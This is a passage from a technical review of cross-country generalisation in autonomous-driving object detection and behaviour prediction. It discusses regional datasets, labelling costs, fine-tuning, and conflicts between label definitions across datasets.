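There is less evidence from other regions. *Comparative Analysis of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD, and RetinaNet for Motorbike Detection* (2025) uses only 198 images from Kigali, Rwanda. For Latin America, the *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) has 200 five-second clips from three Peruvian cities, and its first comparison of people with vision-language models used seven videos. Neither dataset is large enough to measure reliably how much performance a detector trained in another country loses.

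Bangladesh has more data. *Automatic Vehicle Detection using DETR* (2025) describes 9,825 smartphone images from nine districts, with 13 vehicle classes. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) adds hazard labels to existing Bangladeshi images, along with tests for geographic bias. Wang's study includes South-East Asia through the Singapore part of nuScenes, but the published scores combine Singapore with Boston.

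A change of country can also hide a change of light or weather, as happened in the comparison of American and Swiss roads. In examples from *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), a detector trained on Cityscapes did well on American city streets in daylight but failed at night and in glare.

### Recognising road users and predicting what they will do

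Ibanez-Guzman, Taourarti and colleagues at Renault and Jawaharlal Nehru University argue in ERCIM News 141 that driving data have a "locality", meaning that recordings reflect the roads, laws and driving skills of the place where they were made. Most training data come from the northern hemisphere, so the researchers expect driver-assistance systems to work less well and less safely in many poorer countries, which could reinforce existing differences in road safety.

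The article makes an argument and reports no new experiment. The Indian results support its claim that perception is worse when the training data come from elsewhere. They don't test its claim about safety. Testing that would require crash or near-crash rates for the same system in several countries.

The argument also combines recognition with prediction, and culture may matter more for prediction. A detector can find a person standing at the kerb equally well in a photograph from a city where drivers usually stop and in one from a city where people step into gaps in moving traffic. Predicting whether the person will step out requires knowledge of local habits, which may not be visible in either photograph.

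In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) define driving culture as the informal pattern of behaviour that local drivers share. Their method splits a driving model into a general part, which it keeps, and a set of preferences, which it re-estimates from local recordings. They trained a model on German highway data and adjusted it with 1.33% of a Chinese dataset.

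Time to collision is the time before a car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In one Chinese example, the model's time to collision differed from a human driver's by 0.95 seconds on average. The difference was 3.43 seconds for a model trained on 30% of the Chinese data, but that model was of a different type, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of German data from the benefit of the method. Speeds were also much higher in the German recordings, which may reflect speed limits and congestion as much as culture.

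Studies of these differences have usually compared only a few countries, according to *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include some of the Renault engineers, compares how drivers follow other cars and slow down in ten datasets from several countries.

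### Worldwide data, local data or a statistical correction

A developer could try to cover every country in one dataset, and online video is a cheap source of images. Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) selected 36,204 hours of ordinary driving from YouTube for *CROWD*, covering 238 countries and territories. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours from 63 countries and regions for *ScenePilot-4K*.

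Labelling is the most expensive step, and both projects rely on existing detectors to produce most of their labels. In ScenePilot-4K, a YOLO detector labels only vehicles, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles and pedestrians, so auto-rickshaws have no label of their own. The detector also probably makes more mistakes in the places that most need new data. Labelling 3,000 images by hand from each of the 63 countries and regions would mean labelling 189,000 in total.

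The evidence that worldwide data help in a new country is also limited. A small vision-language model trained on ScenePilot-4K scored 65.4 on the project's main tests, compared with 53.3 for GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model. But the training and test videos cover the same regions, and the same automatic process labelled both. The project also defines tests on countries left out of training, which are a better check.

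Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of local data, has stronger support. In Wang's 2020 study, fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes worked about as well as the size correction on Argoverse and Lyft, and better on Waymo. Detectors first trained on Lyft or Waymo and then fine-tuned on 20 German scenes matched a detector trained from scratch on 500.

However, very small samples can be misleading. Using ten nuScenes scenes slightly lowered the scores of all three detectors trained on other American datasets. Ten scenes are also unlikely to include a rare vehicle or an unusual sign.

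The Bengaluru project gives a more realistic idea of the labelling effort required. Paid experts labelled about 3,000 images, and a detector fine-tuned on roughly 2,700 of them scored 0.70 on the rest, across 14 classes including auto-rickshaws. The researchers then recruited 565 students to label 26,646 images. About five people checked each image, so each student checked about 234 on average.

Crowd labels have errors too. In a check against expert labels, 78% of the BMD-45 boxes matched, 16% were vehicles the volunteers had missed, and 6% were false. A developer also needs a separate local test set and has to repeat the work for each new market.

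The statistical correction takes the least work, since it needs only three averages and some further training. It suits differences that a few numbers can describe, such as car size. It can't teach a detector to recognise an auto-rickshaw or a new sign, and sales figures may not match the vehicles or the labels in the new place. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Hafez and colleagues, 2022) provides 12,000 labelled lidar frames from Indian traffic, which researchers could use to test the correction on a very different mix of vehicles.

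### When foreign data may lower local accuracy

Adding foreign images can make a detector worse when the datasets' labels conflict. If auto-rickshaws are labelled in Indian street images but left unlabelled in a second dataset, training rewards the detector for finding them in one set and penalises it for finding them in the other. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) combined IDD with nuImages, which has no auto-rickshaw label, and avoided this kind of conflict by having two annotators add the missing classes by hand.

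Datasets can also define boxes differently. BMD-45 draws one box around a motorcycle and its rider, while IDD usually boxes only the motorcycle. If the motorcycle is 1.1 metres high, the top of the rider's head is at 1.7 metres and the boxes are equally wide, their IoU is 1.1 / 1.7, or about 0.65. If a detector learned one definition and was tested on the other, its detection would be counted as wrong at any IoU threshold above 0.65, even though it had found the motorcycle.

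Differences in car size create a compromise even when every label is correct. Suppose a detector trained on both KITTI and Waymo gives every car a size halfway between the two averages. Even with perfect placement, its IoU with an average car would be 0.72 in KITTI and 0.74 in Waymo, and a small error in position would push either below 0.70. The detector could instead learn to tell the two places apart and size cars accordingly, since Wang and colleagues found that a network could identify the dataset almost perfectly from the lidar points on a car. But a size rule tied to one sensor or place might fail in a third country.

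Adding foreign images to a local training set may do less harm than replacing local images with them. In the BDD100K experiments, images from other times of day reduced daytime accuracy mainly when they replaced daytime images. However, none of these cross-country studies compared a detector trained on local images alone with one trained on the same local images plus foreign ones. A developer could run that comparison on local roads left out of training, scoring each class separately, to see whether the foreign images help.
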